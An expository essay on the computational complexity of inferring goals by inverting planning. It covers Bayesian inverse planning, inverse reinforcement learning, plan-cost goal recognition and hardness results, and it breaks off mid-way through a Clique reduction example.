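# The computational complexity of inferring goals by inverting planning

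## How goals are inferred by inverting a planner, and how the cost is measured

Goal inference means working out what someone wants from what they do. People do it with little effort, for instance when they guess which shop a neighbour is heading for. Psychologists and researchers in automated planning and machine learning have written programs that do it too. Many of these programs compute how a sensible actor would behave under each possible goal, then infer the goal by comparing those predictions with the actor's behaviour. Depending on the version of the task, this computation ranges from trivial to infeasible. Computational complexity theory classifies the versions by how hard they are to compute.

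*Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) begins with a woman on a street who stops, turns round and runs back the way she came. An onlooker may conclude that she has changed her mind about where to go, that she has finished one errand, such as posting a letter, and is off to the next, or that she is just erratic. The onlooker weighs each explanation by how likely it was before she turned and how natural the sudden turn would be if that explanation were true.

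### From a planner to a probability

Bayes' rule puts that weighing into numbers:

P(goal | actions) ∝ P(actions | goal) × P(goal)

P(goal) is the prior, the probability the observer gives a goal before seeing any actions. P(actions | goal) is the likelihood, the probability that an actor with that goal would take the observed actions. P(goal | actions) is the posterior, the probability the observer gives the goal after seeing the actions. The sign ∝ means "proportional to". To get the posterior, the observer multiplies the prior by the likelihood for every candidate goal, then divides each product by the sum of all the products so that the results add up to 1. The observer can't infer a goal that isn't among the candidates, however well it would explain the actions.

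Baker and colleagues compute the likelihood of actions given a goal from a model of planning. They call this method inverse planning, by analogy with the old description of vision as inverse graphics. An observer could also estimate the likelihood from records of what people with known goals did in the past, but those records would no longer be useful if someone built a wall across the usual route. A likelihood computed from a planning model adjusts to the wall automatically.

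The planning model is a Markov decision process, or MDP. An MDP consists of the states the world can be in, the actions available in each state, the probability that an action leads from one state to another, and the rewards or costs of acting. The actor can see the current state. In golf, for example, the state includes the hole, the score and the position of the ball, an action is a choice of club and shot, the probabilities account for difficult shots going astray, and every stroke costs 1.

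A policy specifies which action the actor takes in each state, or the probability of each action. The value of a state is the total reward the actor can expect from that state onwards. If there are only costs, the value is minus the expected remaining cost. The value of an action in a state, usually written Q, is the value of the state it leads to (averaged over the possibilities, if there are several) minus the action's cost. An optimal policy always takes an action with the highest Q. Planners solve the forward problem, which is to find what an actor with a known goal would do.

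Real actors dither and take wrong turnings. If the observer's model allowed only perfect plans, one misstep would reduce the probability of the true goal to zero. Baker and colleagues therefore use a softer rule, under which the actor picks an action with probability

P(action | state, goal) = exp(β × Q(state, action)) ÷ the sum of exp(β × Q) over all available actions.

An actor who follows this rule is Boltzmann-rational. The actor sometimes takes worse actions, but less often than better ones, and the parameter β ≥ 0 sets how much less often. At β = 0 the actor chooses uniformly at random among the available actions, and when β is large it almost always takes the best one. The likelihood of a sequence of actions is the product of the probabilities of its steps, provided that each action leads where the actor intended.

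### A corridor with two goals

For example, suppose an actor stands in the middle of a corridor of seven squares, with goal A three steps to the left and goal B three steps to the right. The actor can step only left or right, each step costs 1, and β is 1. The observer initially thinks A and B are equally likely. The actor then steps right.

Suppose that the goal is B. Stepping right and carrying on costs 3 in total, the step itself and two more. Stepping left first costs 5, because the actor then has four squares to cover to get to B. The two Q-values are −3 and −5, and the choice rule gives

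P(right | B) = e⁻³ ÷ (e⁻³ + e⁻⁵) ≈ 0.88.

If the goal is A, the two costs swap and P(right | A) is about 0.12. The priors are equal and cancel, so P(B | right) = 0.88 ÷ (0.88 + 0.12) = 0.88.

The actor steps right again. The observer needs a fresh set of costs, since the actor now stands on a different square.

| Actor's position | Goal | Cost if the actor steps right | Cost if the actor steps left | P(right given goal) |
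|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle | A | 5 | 3 | 0.12 |
| Middle | B | 3 | 5 | 0.88 |
| One square right of middle | A | 6 | 4 | 0.12 |
| One square right of middle | B | 2 | 4 | 0.88 |

The likelihood of the two steps is 0.881 × 0.881, or about 0.776, under goal B, and 0.119 × 0.119, or about 0.014, under goal A. P(B) therefore rises to 0.776 ÷ 0.790, or about 0.98. Each step to the right multiplies the odds of B by e², roughly 7.4, and a step back to the left would divide them by the same amount. The strength of this evidence depends on β. With β at 0.5, one step right would raise P(B) only to 0.73.

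All of these probabilities depend on the costs of plans. The table has eight such costs, covering two goals, two possible actions and two positions. Four are for steps the actor never took, and four are for a goal the actor probably does not have. In a corridor, the observer can find them by counting squares. In a maze, a planner has to find them separately for each goal, because a square's distance to A is generally no guide to its distance to B. One sweep outward from a goal gives the distance of every square from that goal, but each candidate goal still needs its own planning run.

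In the corridor, each state's value comes from the shortest plan. *Bayesian models of human action understanding*, an earlier paper by Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe, sets the value of a state to the expected cost for an actor who keeps choosing noisily until reaching the goal. The planner must then compute the values and the noisy policy together, because each depends on the other. This takes more computation, and inference still requires a plan for every goal.

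People seem to consider how long the routes not taken would have been. In the 2009 experiments, participants watched a dot move around the end of a wall. In one version the wall was solid, and in another it had a gap that gave a shorter route to goal B. The dot took the same path in both. As the model predicts, participants gave B a clearly lower probability when there was a gap, because a dot heading for B would have gone through it.

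In a broader test of the fit, Baker and colleagues asked sixteen participants to rate the likelihood of three marked goals at various moments in 99 short animations of a dot moving on a 17-by-9 grid. A planning model in which the goal can change along the way correlated with the average ratings at 0.97, and a model with one fixed goal at 0.82. A rule of thumb that uses only the dot's latest move reached 0.96, which makes the result less decisive. The rule of thumb failed mainly on displays where the last move was ambiguous and the earlier path was informative. A later experiment, in which participants saw several complete paths and then predicted a new one, separated the models better. A model that allows for stops on the way to the goal correlated with their predictions at 0.96, while the changing-goal model and the rule of thumb, both extended to cover the task, correlated at 0.54.

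There is decent evidence that people's judgments resemble the output of inverse planning in small mazes. This has little bearing on how much computation the method needs, because any computer can easily handle a grid of 153 squares with three marked goals. Van Rooij, Kwisthout and colleagues (2011), in *Intentional communication*, object to this style of test because models of goal inference that work in toy scenarios with very few possible actions and goals may not scale up to realistic ones.

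### Goals from a list, and reward functions

In the corridor and the mazes, the observer chooses the goal from a list. Researchers in automated planning study the same task under the name goal recognition. Ramírez and Geffner (2010), in *Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners*, compute a probability for each goal in a given set. They derive a goal's likelihood from the difference between the cost of reaching it in a way that fits the observations and the cost of reaching it in a way that does not. Computing these costs takes two calls to an ordinary planner for each goal. They assume that actions have deterministic effects and that both actor and observer know the starting situation completely. Their formula differs from the one in the corridor, but it also uses plan costs for every candidate goal.

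Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) works without a list of candidate goals. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, define it as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour in an MDP. A reward function assigns a number to each state, or to each action in each state. A single goal is a special case (every step has a reward of −1 until the actor arrives), but a reward function can also express a trade-off, such as a walker's willingness to go two streets further to avoid a main road. In the seven-square corridor, goal recognition involves choosing between two goals, whereas IRL with one reward for each square involves inferring seven real numbers.

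Ng and Russell describe the set of reward functions under which a given policy is optimal. For rewards that depend only on the state, the condition is that in every state, the policy's action leads to successor states whose expected value is at least as high as after any other action. Oh derives it in the lecture slides *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. A reward of zero everywhere meets this condition for every policy, because all actions then tie. Doubling all the rewards also does not change which policy is optimal. An observer who wants one reward function therefore needs a further preference, such as a prior.

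A list of goals can have the same problem. Baker and colleagues point out that infinitely many goals can explain any behaviour, because an observer can always add intermediate stops to a goal until it matches the path exactly. In the earlier paper, they showed people a mouse running to a piece of cheese along a path that fit two goals, "get to the cheese" and "get to the cheese by way of a particular spot". Observers at first leaned towards the simpler goal. As the mouse kept passing through the spot from new starting points, they grew more confident in the complicated goal with each run. A prior that favours simple goals, combined with a likelihood that is higher for goals that fit the path closely, produces this pattern.

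Goal inference can be difficult because the data fit several goals equally well, or because finding the goal that fits best takes too long. Writers on the subject often raise these two problems together, but hardness results concern only the second. As an example of the first, suppose that the corridor continues to the right and a third goal, C, lies one square beyond B. Each step from the middle to B is exactly as probable under C as under B, so no amount of computing can tell the two apart from those steps, but watching whether the actor stops at B can. Factoring illustrates the second problem. The number 8,633 has only one prime factorization, 89 × 97, and a product of two large primes determines its factors just as completely. Yet if the primes are well chosen and run to several hundred digits, no publicly known method lets an ordinary computer find them in any practicable time. Similarly,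 one candidate goal may fit far better than the rest, but the observer would have to go through an astronomical number of candidates to find it. Further observations remove ambiguity but need not shorten this search.

### How complexity theory measures cost

Seconds depend on the machine, so theorists count elementary steps and study how the count grows with the size of the input, meaning the number of symbols that it takes to write the input down. They usually consider the worst case, the input of a given size on which the algorithm is slowest. The great divide is between polynomial growth, where the count stays below some fixed power of the size n, such as n² or n³, and exponential growth, such as 2ⁿ. For small inputs the divide hardly shows. The primer that van Rooij and colleagues attach to their paper has a table from which these figures come:

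| n | n² | n³ | 2ⁿ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 1,024 |
| 20 | 400 | 8,000 | 1,048,576 |
| 50 | 2,500 | 125,000 | over 10¹⁵ |
| 100 | 10,000 | 1,000,000 | over 10³⁰ |

At a billion steps a second, a computer gets through 100³ steps in a thousandth of a second. For 2⁵⁰ steps it needs about 13 days, and for 2¹⁰⁰ about 40 trillion years. A machine a thousand times faster makes no real difference to the last figure. This is why computer scientists call a problem tractable if some algorithm solves it in polynomial time, and intractable otherwise. The class of problems with polynomial-time algorithms is P. (Membership of P does not guarantee speed in practice, since n⁵⁰ is also a polynomial, but natural problems seldom behave so badly.)

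The class NP contains the problems whose proposed solutions a computer can check in polynomial time. Suppose you have a list of who knows whom in a town and want to know whether 50 people there are all acquainted with one another. Given 50 names, checking takes 1,225 look-ups, one for each pair. Finding the names can be much harder, because the number of possible groups of 50 is enormous. The general version of this problem, called Clique, is NP-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as every problem in NP. A polynomial-time algorithm for any NP-hard problem would give one for every problem in NP, so P and NP would be the same class. Most mathematicians believe that they are different, but nobody has proved it, so NP-hardness rules out a polynomial-time algorithm only on the assumption that P ≠ NP.

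Proofs of NP-hardness work by reduction. The prover takes a problem already known to be NP-hard, such as Clique, and gives a fast method for rewriting any instance of it as an instance of the new problem, so that a solution to the new instance yields a solution to the old one. A fast algorithm for the new problem would then solve Clique quickly too. Van Rooij and colleagues prove that goal inference is hard by rewriting Clique as a goal inference problem. Rewriting goal inference as Clique would show only that goal inference is no harder than Clique.

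Some problems appear to be harder still. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with an amount of memory polynomial in the input size, however long it takes. Because a computer can reuse memory but not time, even a modest amount of memory allows very long computations. For example, a hundred bits can pass through 2¹⁰⁰ different settings before one repeats. PSPACE includes all of NP, and researchers believe, again without proof, that its hardest problems, called PSPACE-complete, lie outside NP. Planning problems are often PSPACE-complete, because the shortest plan can be vastly longer than the description of the task, and then even checking a proposed plan step by step takes too long.

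The difficulty of a hard problem may come from a single quantity, k. The problem is fixed-parameter tractable for k if some algorithm solves it in time f(k) × nᶜ, where n is the input size, f can grow arbitrarily fast, and c is a constant that does not depend on k. With k = 10 and n = 1,000, an algorithm that needs 2ᵏ × n steps finishes after about a million steps. An algorithm that needs nᵏ steps would take 10³⁰, and it does not qualify because the exponent of n depends on k. If k stays small in the situations that matter, a fixed-parameter tractable problem can be manageable for very large inputs, even if it is NP-hard.

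All these labels apply to a specific problem with a specific form of input, so "goal inference is NP-hard" means nothing until someone has specified both. A room with 30 light switches shows why. An explicit description lists all 1,073,741,824 states of the room. A compact description names the 30 switches and gives the rule that flipping a switch changes only that switch. An algorithm that visits every state once runs in time proportional to the length of the explicit description, which counts as fast, but exponential in the length of the compact one, which counts as intractable.

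The difficulty of inferring goals depends just as much on what the input already contains. In the version that van Rooij and colleagues analyse, the observer receives the observed actions and states, together with a network of probabilities linking goals, actions and states, and must return the most probable combination of goals. Because the network includes the probability of each action given the goals, the planning has in effect already been done, and it contributes nothing to the hardness they prove. In the mazes of Baker and colleagues, by contrast, the observer must do the planning, but for only three marked goals.

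### Where the cost comes from

Part of the computation goes into planning for each candidate goal. Every likelihood in the corridor example came from plan costs, so if finding a single plan takes a lot of computation, inference does too, even with only two candidate goals. How much computation planning takes depends heavily on whether the world is described explicitly or compactly.

The number of candidates is a separate source of difficulty, and it would remain even if planning took no computation. People pursue several goals at once; van Rooij and colleagues give the example of someone who stops tying a shoelace to scratch an itchy chin. If an actor can have or lack each of 20 independent goals, there are 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, combinations. Allowing stops along the way also adds candidates. On the 153-square grid, three final goals with at most one stop each, anywhere on the grid, give up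 to 462 candidates. Exactly two stops in a fixed order give up to 70,227. An observer who plans for each candidate separately has to run the planner that many times.

The third source is hidden information. In the corridor and the mazes, the actor sees the whole state of the world and the observer sees every move. An actor who sees only part of the world acts on beliefs that may be wrong, so a walk in the wrong direction may come from a mistaken belief about where the goal is. The observer has to consider pairs of goals and beliefs, and the planner has to plan for an actor whose beliefs change as they see more. Baker and colleagues kept to the fully visible case partly because it is much simpler to compute, and they note that optimal planning in a partially observable MDP (POMDP) is itself intractable.

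## The cost of planning for each candidate goal

When the input lists every state of the world, planning for a candidate goal takes polynomial time, and so does working out which rewards fit a known policy. If the input instead describes the world with variables and rules, planning is PSPACE-complete, and so is a standard form of goal recognition, even with only two candidate goals.

### With every state listed

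An MDP with S states and A actions, written out in full, is essentially a table of next-state probabilities. Textbook methods find an optimal policy in time polynomial in the size of this table. The input also lists the candidate goals, so an observer who runs one such planner per goal still finishes in polynomial time.

IRL cannot plan for each candidate in turn, because there are infinitely many reward functions. Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* gives a test that covers all of them at once. Suppose the observer knows the actor's whole policy and relabels the actions so that the policy chooses a₁ in every state. R is the list of unknown rewards, one per state. P₁ is the table of next-state probabilities under a₁, with one row per state, and Pₐ is the corresponding table for another action a. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes a reward that comes one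 step later count for γ times as much.

An actor who keeps to the policy collects R now and γ times the value of the next state afterwards, so the values satisfy V = R + γP₁V. Solving for V gives V = (I − γP₁)⁻¹R, where I is the identity matrix. The requirement that a₁ lead to next states at least as valuable on average as any other action does becomes P₁V ≥ PₐV. Substituting for V gives Ng and Russell's condition:

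(P₁ − Pₐ)(I − γP₁)⁻¹R ≥ 0, for every action a other than a₁.

The observer knows every term that multiplies R, so the condition is a set of S × (A − 1) linear inequalities in S unknowns. Linear programming, which optimises a linear quantity under linear constraints, finds a solution in polynomial time.

In this calculation, the actor has already chosen a policy, so the observer only has to evaluate it and check that no single departure would improve on it. The observer does not have to plan, which would require choosing among Aˢ policies (A options in each of S states).

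A corridor of two squares has unknown reward x on the left and y on the right, and the actor can stay or cross. The observed policy is to cross from left to right and then stay there. Under this policy, with discount factor γ, the right square is worth y ÷ (1 − γ) and the left square is worth x + γy ÷ (1 − γ). Crossing from the left and staying on the right are both optimal exactly when the right square is worth at least as much as the left. The difference between the two values is y − x, so the policy is optimal for every pair of rewards with y ≥ x, which is half of the plane.

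Any constant reward, including zero, passes this test. It gives every state the same value, and since each row of P₁ and of Pₐ adds up to 1, both actions lead to the same average value. To avoid these trivial rewards, Ng and Russell choose the reward that most sharply separates the observed policy from the alternatives, which keeps the problem a linear program. If the rewards in the two-square corridor must lie between −1 and 1, maximising the gap gives x = −1 and y = 1. This choice is sensible, but x = 0 and y = 0.1 fit the observed behaviour equally well.

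### The set of all rewards that fit

Some theorists now avoid picking one reward and try to recover the whole feasible reward set, which contains every reward function under which the observed policy is optimal. Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli (2023), in *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, work with tasks that last a fixed number of steps, H, and with rewards that can depend on the step h, the state s and the action a. A reward function r belongs to the set exactly when it has the form

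rₕ(s, a) = Vₕ(s) − (expected Vₕ₊₁ of the next state) − Dₕ(s, a),

where V assigns a number to every state at every step and is zero after the last one. D is zero for actions that the actor sometimes takes and can be any non-negative number for actions that the actor never takes. To see why this works, add the expected future value to both sides. An action that the actor takes is then worth Vₕ(s), and any other action is worth Vₕ(s) minus a penalty, so the actor's choices are always among the best. An observer can generate as many feasible rewards as desired by choosing V and D and doing one pass of arithmetic through the table, as long as the chosen numbers keep the reward within its permitted range.

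The formula does not use how often the actor takes each action. If someone takes the left fork on one morning in a hundred and the right fork on the others, the formula implies that they find the two forks equally good, because an optimal actor never takes a worse action. Under a Boltzmann-rational model, the same record would be strong evidence that they prefer the right fork.

Because so little computation is needed, most of the recent theory concerns sample complexity, the number of observations an observer needs to reach a given accuracy. Sample complexity is distinct from running time. A method that needs a million samples takes at least a million steps to read them, but a method that needs only ten may still take exponential time to process them.

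Metelli and colleagues let the observer ask about any state, both what the actor would do there and where each action would lead. They prove that any method needs a number of samples of order at least

(H³SA ÷ ε²) × (log(1/δ) + S)

to recover the feasible set to within ε with probability at least 1 − δ. They measure the error by how far a reward in either set can be from its nearest neighbour in the other. Halving ε quadruples the bound, doubling the number of steps multiplies it by eight, and doubling a large number of states roughly quadruples it. Simply sampling every state and action equally often matches the bound up to logarithmic factors. The data requirement can be heavy, but it is polynomial in the number of states.

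Metelli and colleagues also found that restricting rewards to depend on the state alone, as in Ng and Russell's inequalities, can make the feasible set unstable. When rewards depend on both state and action, a small error in the estimated transition probabilities moves the set only a little. In their counterexample for state-only rewards, the observed action leads to one of two states with probability slightly above one half, and the observer estimates it at slightly below. This reverses the required order of the two states' rewards, so the estimated set is at least 1 away from the true one on a scale from −1 to 1, however small the error.

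Zhao, Wang and Bai (2024), in *Is Inverse Reinforcement Learning Harder than Standard Reinforcement Learning?*, compare the task with ordinary reinforcement learning, where the learner knows the reward and looks for a good policy. Because the zero reward always fits, they too try to recover the whole set of feasible rewards. Their algorithm works from a fixed collection of recorded episodes. It estimates the transition probabilities and the actor's policy by counting, puts the estimates into the formula for feasible rewards, and subtracts a penalty where data are scarce, so that with high probability it overestimates no reward. It returns the formula with the estimates filled in, because the set is infinite and cannot be listed. The algorithm needs a polynomial amount of data and runs in polynomial time.

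The number of episodes it needs grows like H⁴ × S × C × L ÷ ε², ignoring minor terms. C measures how badly the recorded behaviour covers the situations that matter. L measures how rich a family of rewards the observer wants to recover, and is at most about S. Apart from L, this resembles the rate for ordinary reinforcement learning from recorded data, and on that basis Zhao and colleagues call IRL "no harder" in this setting. Their lower bound matches the dependence on the number of states only when there are at least as many actions as states, and most worlds have fewer. On the 153-square grid with four moves, the two bounds differ by a factor of about 38, not counting factors of H.

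The comparison also depends on having suitable data. *Offline Inverse RL* objects that, with partial coverage, the guarantee holds only if the recorded behaviour is close enough to the actor's own, even though seeing the actor's choices should intuitively be enough to find at least one reward that explains them, regardless of whose behaviour determined which states the data cover. One response, described in *Reward Compatibility* (2025), is to learn the tightest subset and the tightest superset of the feasible set that the data can determine. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) extends the feasible-set approach to actors who do not behave optimally.

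All these polynomial bounds for explicit worlds depend on the number of states, S. The room with 30 light switches has over a billion states, so Ng and Russell's linear program would have over a billion unknowns. They also consider writing the reward as a weighted sum of a few features. This reduces the unknowns to a few weights, but there is still an inequality for every state and every alternative action unless the observer checks only a sample of the inequalities.

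### With variables and rules

Planning researchers describe worlds compactly because the worlds they care about have too many states to list. *Goal Recognition via Linear Programming* (Meneguzzi, Pereira and colleagues, 2024) uses a common format called SAS⁺, which describes a planning problem with variables that each have finitely many values, a starting state, a goal that fixes the values of some of the variables, and operators. An operator is an action with preconditions, which must hold before the actor can use it, and effects, which are the changes it makes to the variables. Every operator in the paper's version has a cost of 1.

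A planning problem with a compact description can be easy to solve, or it can require an extremely long plan. If every switch in the room works independently, turning all 30 on takes 30 flips, and any program can find them. If instead the actor can turn a switch on only when all the switches before it are on, and doing so turns all of those off, then exactly one move is available at any time and the switches count upwards in binary. Getting from all off to all on then takes 2³⁰ − 1, or 1,073,741,823, moves. The new rules need only thirty operators and still fit on a page, but the plan is too long for anyone to write out by hand.

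Deciding whether a SAS⁺ task has a plan is PSPACE-complete, a result Meneguzzi and colleagues credit to Bäckström and Nebel. Bylander showed the same in 1994 for STRIPS, an older format whose variables are true or false. Polynomial memory is enough because a computer that always guessed the right next operator would need to store only the current state and a step count. By Savitch's theorem, exhaustive search can replace the guessing if the memory is squared, which is still polynomial. The problem is also at least as hard as every other problem in PSPACE, because variables can represent a computer's memory cells and operators its instructions. A plan that reaches a certain goal then exists exactly when a computation with polynomial memory halts with the answer yes.

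### Comparing the costs of plans

Ramírez and Geffner's method for recognising goals relies entirely on such plans. For each candidate goal, a planner finds the lowest-cost plan that fits the observations, meaning it contains the observed actions in order, possibly with others in between. One way to make an ordinary planner do this is to add a variable that counts the observations matched so far and to make matching all of them part of the goal. The planner then finds a reference cost for the same goal, and the observer subtracts it from the cost of the fitting plan. The method returns the goals with the smallest difference, for which the observed actions are the least wasteful.

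An example from Meneguzzi and colleagues shows why the subtraction matters. After one observed action, the lowest-cost plan consistent with it costs 4 for the first goal and 3 for the second, so an observer comparing only these costs would choose the second goal. Without the observation, the lowest-cost plans for the two goals cost 4 and 1. The observed action therefore adds nothing to the cost of reaching the first goal but adds 2 to the cost of reaching the second, which favors the first goal.

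Published versions of the method compare the fitting plan with different reference plans. Ramírez and Geffner used the lowest-cost plan overall in 2009 and the lowest-cost plan that misses at least one observation in 2010. Meneguzzi and colleagues, following a restatement by Masters and Sardina, return to the lowest-cost plan overall in their formal definition and call it effectively the same as the 2010 version.

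The corridor shows where the two part. The actor has taken the step from the middle square to the square on its right.

| Goal | Cheapest plan with that step | Cheapest plan of any kind | Cheapest plan without that step |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (left end) | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| B (right end) | 3 | 3 | none exists |

For goal A the difference is 2 with either reference. For goal B it is 0 when the reference is the cheapest plan of any kind. When the reference is the cheapest plan without the step, it is minus infinity, because no route to B avoids that step. (In the first calculation for the corridor, the alternative was to step left first. Here even that plan counts as fitting, since the actor takes the observed step later on.)

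The lowest-cost plan for a goal is either the lowest-cost plan that fits the observations or the lowest-cost plan that doesn't, so using it as the reference turns every negative difference into 0. The two versions give the same difference for goals where the observed actions were a detour. If the observations lie on the best route to several goals, the simpler reference leaves those goals tied, while the 2010 version can still favour the goal for which avoiding the observed actions would have added the most cost.

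### Goal recognition is as hard as planning

All these versions require the costs of optimal plans, which are easy to compute when the world's states are listed explicitly. On the 153-square grid with five observed steps, the planner tracks the current square and how many observations it has matched. This gives 153 × 6 = 918 combinations for each goal, which a simple search covers instantly. When the world is described compactly instead, the same method becomes computationally hard because planning is hard.

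Meneguzzi and colleagues state that finding the set of goals with the smallest difference is PSPACE-complete. They argue this from the two costs separately: computing the cheapest cost of a goal is PSPACE-complete, and computing the cost of the cheapest fitting plan is no harder. This does establish that goal recognition is in PSPACE, since a computer can work out one cost at a time and reuse the memory. But it doesn't establish that goal recognition is PSPACE-hard, because a difference can be easy to find even if both of its terms are hard to compute, as when the terms are known to be equal.

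A short reduction, which is not part of their proof, closes the gap. It turns any planning task with goal g into a goal recognition task with the same variables, operators and starting state, no observations, and two candidate goals. One candidate is g, and the other is already true at the start, so doing nothing achieves it. The definitions permit this because an observation sequence can contain any number of the actor's actions, including none. The sequence must also come from a plan for one of the candidates, and the empty plan for the second goal meets that requirement.

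With no observations to match, every plan fits. The trivial goal's two costs are both 0, so their difference is 0. If some plan reaches g, its two costs are also equal, so g belongs in the answer too. If no plan reaches g, both costs are infinite and their difference is undefined, so the definition needs a convention that an unreachable goal never counts as an answer. Meneguzzi and colleagues include this condition in a closely related definition in the same paper. With this convention, g belongs in the answer exactly when it is reachable, so a program that recognises goals can decide whether any given planning task has a plan. Goal recognition is therefore PSPACE-hard even with two candidates and no observations, which means the hardness doesn't depend on having many goals or ambiguous observations.

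This conclusion does not depend on the choice of reference. Suppose the planning problem also includes an action that changes nothing, such as a wave of the hand, and the only observation is one wave. Every reachable goal then costs exactly 1 more with the wave than without it, whichever reference the observer uses, and unreachable goals are ruled out as before.

A sensible observer might list only goals that the actor can reach. A longer construction covers that case, with an optimal plan of any kind as the reference. The actor has two ways to make a new fact, "done", true. The first is to take an action called "start", which unlocks the original operators, use them to reach g, and then take a final action that makes "done" true. The second doesn't need "start" and instead runs a counter like the one made of light switches, with enough extra switches that counting to the end takes longer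 than any plan the first route could require. The candidate goals are "done" and "has started", both reachable, and the observer sees only the action "start".

The observed action, "start", adds no steps to the shortest plan for "has started". It also adds none for "done" if g is reachable, because the shortest plan then includes "start" anyway. If g is unreachable, only the counter can achieve "done", and "start" adds one unnecessary step, which removes "done" from the answer. The observer still has to determine whether g is reachable.

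This kind of hardness concerns the worst case, and planners handle many large tasks well. But Meneguzzi and colleagues say that exact costs take a lot of computation in practice, and most recognition programs estimate them, for example with landmarks (steps that every plan must include) or linear programs.

### A time limit lowers the class

A limit on plan length would rule out the counter, which takes exponentially many steps. *Technical Report: Time-Bounded Resilience* (Ban Kirigin, Comer and colleagues, 2024) studies planning under such a limit. Its running example is a researcher who must reach a conference in Dubrovnik in time for the main event, although flights may be late and the organisers may move the event.

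Their report contains a result that "the goal recognition problem is NP-complete". This problem shares its name with the one in the PSPACE result but is a different task, so the result is not a milder version of the PSPACE one. The input is a snapshot of the world and a goal description with blanks, such as "the researcher has attended event x". The question is whether the blanks can be filled in so that the description matches the snapshot. The task doesn't involve watching an actor or reconstructing a plan.

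Their results on planning are more relevant, and assume that every action produces at least one fact that becomes available only at a later time. If the description of the world contains m facts, at most m actions fit between two ticks of the clock, so a plan that must finish within T ticks has at most (T + 1) × m steps. When T is fixed in advance, plans stay polynomially long. If the descriptions of forbidden situations are also simple, a computer can check a proposed plan in polynomial time, and planning without disruptions is NP-complete. The same group's earlier resilience problems had no time limit and were PSPACE-complete for systems whose actions leave the number of facts unchanged.

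Disruptions make the problem harder still. With one disruption, the researcher needs a plan such that for every possible disruption there is a new plan that still arrives in time. Each further disruption adds another "for every" and another "there is". Ban Kirigin and colleagues prove that each such pair moves the problem two levels up the polynomial hierarchy, a sequence of complexity classes that starts with P and NP and lies within PSPACE.

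A similar limit would help an observer who recognises goals by comparing plan costs. If only polynomially long plans count, the question "is there a fitting plan that costs at most k?" is in NP. The observer can find both costs for every goal by asking polynomially many such questions. The problem may still be intractable, but programs for NP problems are often fast on instances that arise in practice, and they could handle most of the computation. However, the observer would miss any goal that the actor can reach only by a longer plan.

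### Checking a plan and finding one

Inference is not necessarily hard when planning is, because the observer has a record of what the actor did, and checking a plan can be much easier than finding one. In the scenarios Ban Kirigin and colleagues study, finding a safe plan within the time limit is NP-complete, yet a computer can check in polynomial time that a given plan never passes through a forbidden situation, as long as each description of such a situation has only a few blanks. When the number of blanks is unlimited, even the check becomes intractable (coNP-complete, the counterpart of NP-complete for "no" answers), because the computer has to rule out every way of filling them in.

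How much a record of the actor's actions helps depends on what the observer wants to know. An observer who has seen every action and wants to know only which of the candidate goals the actor achieved can simulate the actions and check the final state. This takes polynomial time, even if finding the actions was infeasible, because they are part of the input. Ng and Russell's observer has a similar advantage, because it is given a complete policy and only has to evaluate it. The cost-difference method loses most of this advantage, because the observer must also work out how much less the actor's other plans would have cost. For example, an onlooker who watches someone restore a scrambled puzzle cube can identify the goal from the final position without knowing how to solve the cube, but would need to know the length of the shortest solution to judge whether the solver wasted moves.

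## The cost of searching over combinations of goals

Inferring goals can take exponential time even if the observer never has to plan, because the actor may be pursuing any of a vast number of combinations of goals. Blokpoel, Kwisthout and colleagues proved in *How Action Understanding can be Rational, Bayesian and Tractable* (2010) that inverse planning is NP-hard. A year later, van Rooij and colleagues extended the result to communication, in which the actor wants the observer to recognise some of the goals. In *A computational-level explanation of the speed of goal inference* (2013), Blokpoel, Wareham and colleagues examined which restrictions would make the inference fast.

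### A network that already contains the plans

The observer's input in this work is a Bayesian network, a set of variables connected by arrows. Each variable has a table of probabilities for its values, with a row for every combination of values of the variables whose arrows point to that variable.

The network for inverse planning has a state variable and an action variable for each time step, and goal variables G₁ to Gₖ that keep the same values throughout. An action depends on the current state and on one or more of the goals. Each new state depends on the previous state and action, so goals affect the world only through what the actor does. A goal variable can be binary, such as whether the actor wants to tie a shoelace, or have many values, such as which shop the actor is heading for.

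The observer sees every state and every action, and must return the most probable joint assignment of goals. This means choosing one value for every goal variable so that the whole combination is as probable as possible given the observations. If every combination has probability zero, the correct output is that no explanation exists. Bayes' rule gives each combination a score:

P(g₁, …, gₖ | actions, states) ∝ P(g₁) × … × P(gₖ) × the product, over all time steps, of P(action | current state, the goals it depends on)

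The score omits the state probabilities because they are the same for every combination of goals once the observer has seen the actions.

Since the tables already hold the probability of each action, scoring a combination takes one look-up per goal and one per action. With 20 goals and 50 actions, that means 70 look-ups and some multiplication. Scoring requires no planning, so any remaining difficulty comes from finding the best combination.

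A large number of combinations is not enough to make the problem hard. If every action depends on only one goal, the score splits into a separate factor for each goal, and the observer can choose the best value of each goal separately. Twenty yes/no goals then require 40 small calculations instead of 1,048,576 larger ones. If a single action depended on all twenty goals, its table would need at least 1,048,576 rows. Trying every combination would then count as polynomial time, because running time is measured relative to the length of the input. Hard cases fall between these two extremes, where each action depends on a few goals and different actions share goals. The tables are short, but a value that fits one action may rule out another.

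### Finding a clique by inferring goals

Van Rooij and colleagues illustrate their reduction from Clique, the problem of finding a group of people who all know one another, with a small graph. In their example, the task is to find three vertices, out of six, that are all joined to one another. The vertices can stand for guests at a dinner party, with an edge between any two guests who know each other.

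Six neighbours live at numbers 1 to 6. The pairs who have met are 1–2, 2–4, 2–5, 3–4, 4–5 and 5–6. A host wants to invite three of them. She writes a guest list, checks that it is in order of house number, then writes an introduction card for each pair of guests who have never met. An onlooker knows who has met whom and sees that the list passes the check and that the host writes no cards, but can't read the list. Whom does the host want to invite?

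The guests are the host's goals. Three yes/no variables are enough to write a number from 1 to 6 in binary, so nine of them encode three guests. The onlooker observes five actions, and each of them is possible only under a certain condition:

| Action | Condition |
|---|---|
| 1 | The first guest's number is lower than the second's |
| 2 | The second guest's number is lower than the third's |
| 3 | The first and second guests have met |
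| 4 | The first and third guests have met |
| 5 | The second and third guests have met |

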